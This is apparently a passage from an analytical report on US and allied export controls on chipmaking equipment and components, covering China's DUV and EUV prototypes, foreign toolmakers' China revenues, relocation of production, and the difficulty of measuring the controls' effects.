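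These scanners still rely on critical foreign parts, mostly from Japan, according to The Information, whose findings Killian (2026) recounts in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the first advanced Chinese scanner has projection lenses from Zeiss, a report summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Shanghai company Yuliangsheng helped to develop the scanner, and SMIC is testing it. Zeiss says that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. UDN's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色* reports that people in the industry suspect the lenses came from China's second-hand market.

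A company can equip one prototype with a second-hand lens, but to build 20 scanners a year from salvaged lenses it would have to find and dismantle 20 machines a year. Huawei, which the Financial Times describes as the coordinator of the effort, is therefore funding replacements. According to UDN, its investment arm has invested in a Fujian optics company that hopes to replace Zeiss, and in a Beijing company developing light sources to replace those of Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton.

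By contrast, staff of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, described its technology at a 2026 trade fair as 100 percent in-house and in mass production, according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026). They may have meant only the design, or only SMEE's simpler machines for older chips. Those include tools that use a longer wavelength, a market in which SMEE had a 4 percent world share in 2024. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the 100 percent figure.

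### The prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype EUV machine in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory, citing two people with knowledge of the project. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's technology. It fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but had not produced a working chip by December 2025. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

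The origin of the parts matters most for component controls. According to Reuters' sources, the project:

- salvages components from older ASML machines
- buys parts made by ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer
- uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon

Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. Auctions in China sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025, according to listings Reuters found. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together, and a camera films each desk.

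Restricted parts reached the project anyway, so this account is evidence against a simple version of the case for component controls. It also contains the most direct testimony that the controls work. The sources say that export restrictions slowed China's progress for years, and that the prototype lags ASML's machines largely because researchers struggled to get optics like those from Zeiss. Optics are the hardest component to replace, so a delay there is what one would expect if the slowest part sets the pace. But the sources are few and anonymous, and they cannot know how fast the work would have gone without the controls.

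In the autumn of 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source in Shanghai and gave a rare public account of the parts it cannot import. The company says that 90 percent of the system is Chinese, but did not say whether it was counting parts or their value. Its staff told reporters that the rest is mainly key parts whose import is blocked, and that Chinese equivalents are less stable, according to UDN's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*. If that is right, the controls made the light source less reliable but did not stop the work. As a start-up looking for investors, Langdao Silex has a reason to advertise both its independence and its obstacles.

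Langdao Silex's EUV light source is weak. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports a claimed output of 15 watts, while the sources ASML introduced for volume production in 2018 and 2019 produced about 250 watts. ASML also measures the power further along the light path, after some of it has been lost, as The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* explains. Langdao Silex did not switch its prototype on at the fair, and the company expects to need three to five years to manufacture a low-power source in volume.

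### What foreign toolmakers earn in China

The controls did not at first reduce foreign toolmakers' sales to China. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compiled published figures through 2024 from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML, Tokyo Electron and the Japanese test-equipment maker Advantest. The three American companies' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figures are estimates), and the other three companies also did better in China than elsewhere.

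CSIS thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese customers bought early, before the next round of restrictions. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, both told investors that Chinese factories would probably buy less soon because they were still absorbing earlier purchases. A Lam Research executive described the same stocking-up a month later.

In the next year the American companies' dependence on China fell, as figures in the Tom's Hardware article on 2025 profits show:

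| Company | Revenue from China, fiscal 2025 | Share of total revenue | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $8.53 billion | 30% | 37% |
| Lam Research | $6.21 billion | 34% | 42% |
| KLA | $4.01 billion | 33% | 43% |

China's share of ASML's net sales fell from 29.1 percent in 2025 to about 16 percent in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times. Some of that drop may reflect higher sales elsewhere, since factories outside China were buying heavily to make chips for artificial intelligence. Applied Materials estimated, according to its finance chief, that US restrictions had together closed off the equivalent of about 10 percent of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in fiscal 2025.

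CSIS argues that the controls moved demand for advanced tools without destroying it, because chips that China cannot make will be made with the same tools in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. It quotes ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who told analysts in 2024 that ASML models world demand for wafers and that the country where they are made does not matter. This weakens the argument that lost Chinese sales must leave Western toolmakers short of money for research, at least for advanced machines. The shift in demand does not help companies whose older models have few buyers outside China.

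Component makers' published sales are much less informative. A company that sells pumps to Applied Materials usually records the sale in the United States or Singapore, even if the finished machine goes to Wuhan. Its direct sales to Naura would be counted under China, along with pumps for display factories and solar-cell plants. A fall in reported China sales could come from the toolmaking rule or from a bad year for solar panels.

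### Moving production and designing out American parts

American toolmakers have moved much of their production for China abroad. CSIS compared the three largest companies' equipment sales in China with all US exports of such equipment there. For every dollar of equipment exported from the United States, the three companies sold $1.10 in China in 2016, $1.50 in 2020 and $3.10 in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the early shift was a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to shipments from the United States. KLA's chief executive made a similar point to investors in 2020, when he said that a new rule would affect tools from California but that the company also had plants in Israel and Singapore.

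The trend continued in 2025, when direct American shipments of tools to China fell by 34 percent to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Chinese customs recorded $5.7 billion of equipment from Singapore, up more than 17 percent, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than double the year before. Shipments from those two countries rose by at least $2.5 billion, while those from the United States fell by about $1 billion. Some of the equipment from Singapore and Malaysia came from non-American companies. The direct product rules largely do not cover older tools sold to unmarked buyers, so this trade could grow lawfully.

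CSIS calls the move one of the most striking effects of the controls, and concludes that a country that restricts only its own exports will lose manufacturing jobs where production is easy to move. Its comparison of company accounts with trade statistics is solid evidence that the move happened, but weaker evidence that the controls caused it, because companies also had tax, wage and customer reasons to expand in Penang and Singapore.

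The toolmaking rule gives companies a reason to move parts production out of China too, as BIS acknowledged in 2023. A company that leaves has to equip a second workshop and test its output before closing the first, and buyers of the finished tools probably bear some of the cost. Other suppliers plan to serve China separately. A representative of an unnamed German firm told City News Service in 2026 that the firm was developing an "only-for-China" system to protect its business there. A Japanese executive quoted by CSIS planned duplicate supply chains, one for each bloc.

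Customers have pushed suppliers to remove American content, which the industry calls "design-out". Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese buyers now require American and other foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep US citizens out of the supply chain. YMTC had already gone further. According to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites, it started a campaign in 2019 to remove American suppliers. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it, and it led to new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, but its managers were reacting to Washington's 2018 decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips.

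YMTC's case shows that American suppliers can lose customers over the threat of a control, even for parts that BIS never restricts. It doesn't show how often the toolmakers that buy valves and generators design out American parts. These toolmakers can replace an American valve with a Japanese one, and since December 2024 those on the Entity List have had little choice but to do so.

### Whether difficulty or the controls explain China's progress

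CSIS mainly argues that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than export controls do. It first notes that China's policy of building its own tools predates the controls. In 2015, three years before the ZTE case, a Chinese government roadmap called for Chinese makers to supply half of the process equipment for chips of 90 to 32 nanometres by 2020, and for China to build its own immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Progress also differed by field. In September 2024, Bernstein expected China to beat the roadmap's targets for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials.

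The CSIS study also compares chipmaking equipment with the equipment for making silicon solar cells, which the United States did not control. China now dominates both solar cells and the equipment for making them. Much of that equipment resembles simpler versions of the machines in a chip factory, and Naura makes both kinds. China's solar equipment industry has moved ahead of its chipmaking equipment industry, which suggests that foreign restrictions were not what made Chinese companies learn to build machines. CSIS attributes the difference to the far greater complexity of chipmaking tools.

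The solar comparison shows that China can replace foreign toolmakers without being provoked by export controls. It does not show whether controls add to that effort, because the two industries differ in both difficulty and controls. Comparisons among chipmaking tools have the same problem. By 2024 Chinese companies had 69 percent of the world market for simple testers, which governments have mostly not restricted, and almost none of the market for scanners, which governments restrict most. Governments chose to control scanners because they are hard to build, so a poor Chinese record in scanners would fit CSIS's explanation whether the controls had a large effect or none.

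ASML's management has argued against the MATCH Act on the grounds that restrictions speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. CSET agrees that they have accelerated China's push to make its own tools, and China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, presents the rise of Chinese toolmakers as a direct response to the controls. Lin Qingyuan, a Bernstein analyst, says factories that cannot count on foreign machines have to work with local suppliers, whose machines improve through use on real production lines. CSIS finds strong evidence that the ZTE case and later controls increased China's desire for its own tools, but distinguishes that desire from the ability to build them.

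These mechanisms need factories to cooperate, and factories have been slow to do so. In May 2026, SMIC founder Richard Chang and AMEC head Gerald Yin appeared together on state television to ask Chinese factories to try more domestic tools, which suggests that the controls alone have not forced factories to help. Yin said that customers still chose foreign machines out of habit. Even established suppliers need 18 to 24 months to qualify a new etching or deposition tool on an advanced line. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) names the lack of close feedback from factories as the main barrier to advanced chips.

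CSIS also found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Growth may have slowed because enthusiasm for local tools was already close to its maximum by 2022, while the new rules made foreign parts and experts harder to get. Chinese factories may instead have been spending their money on stockpiles of foreign tools. CSIS thinks the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The data also omit SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, and include Naura's solar and battery businesses, which brought in about 18 percent of Naura's revenue.

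The study's data end before the December 2024 rules could affect annual figures. CSET's newer data partly support the view that substitution has since sped up. China's world share in deposition tools rose by about one point a year from 2019 to 2024, and by 2.4 points in 2025. Its share in ion implanters fell over the previous five years, then rose by 2.8 points in 2025, just after BIS created a new entry for some implanters. In etching and cleaning tools, however, the 2025 gain was roughly the same as in earlier years. One year of data isn't enough to settle whether the controls caused the faster gains, particularly since Beijing's half-domestic purchasing rule may have begun to affect purchases in the same year.

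### Why the effect of component controls is hard to isolate

Controls on tools and controls on components should have opposite effects on a Chinese toolmaker. A ban on foreign etching machines sends customers to Naura, but a ban on the parts used in those machines makes it harder for Naura to fill the orders. Naura's revenue reflects both effects, so it can't be used alone to measure either one. If revenue grows by 25 percent, it might have grown by 35 percent with free access to American parts, or by 10 percent if customers had been free to buy any American tool.

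The effects of the two kinds of control are hard to separate by timing, because BIS introduced both at once, in October 2022 and again in December 2024. Chinese subsidies also rose throughout this period. According to CSIS, the state put $1.3 billion into Naura in 2021 alone, before most of these rules existed.

An econometric study would need to compare changes in Chinese toolmakers' purchases of parts that BIS restricted and similar parts that it did not. BIS accidentally made something close to this comparison possible on 17 November 2023, when it dropped EAR99 parts from the toolmaking rule but kept listed ones. The difference lasted 12 and a half months, until the Entity List began to require a licence for sales of both to Naura and others in December 2024. Customs headings would not identify the toolmakers' purchases, so the study would have to use suppliers' sales records. It would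 also measure only the effect of an American control while Japanese competitors remain free to sell, so its results would be of little use for judging a control that all the main suppliers applied together.

Patents are easier to count than parts such as valves, and they are good evidence of where engineers are working. Reuters found that a Shanghai team led by Lin Nan, the former head of light-source technology at ASML, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. But patent counts don't reliably show what a control caused, because engineers also file patents to earn grants and recruitment bonuses, and a secret project has reasons not to file any.

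Stockpiles may hide the effect of the controls for years. CSIS found that Chinese factories had bought spare parts as well as machines before they needed them, and the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC hold enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion. If a toolmaker stockpiled three years' supply of a restricted pump in 2022, its production would not have suffered until 2025.
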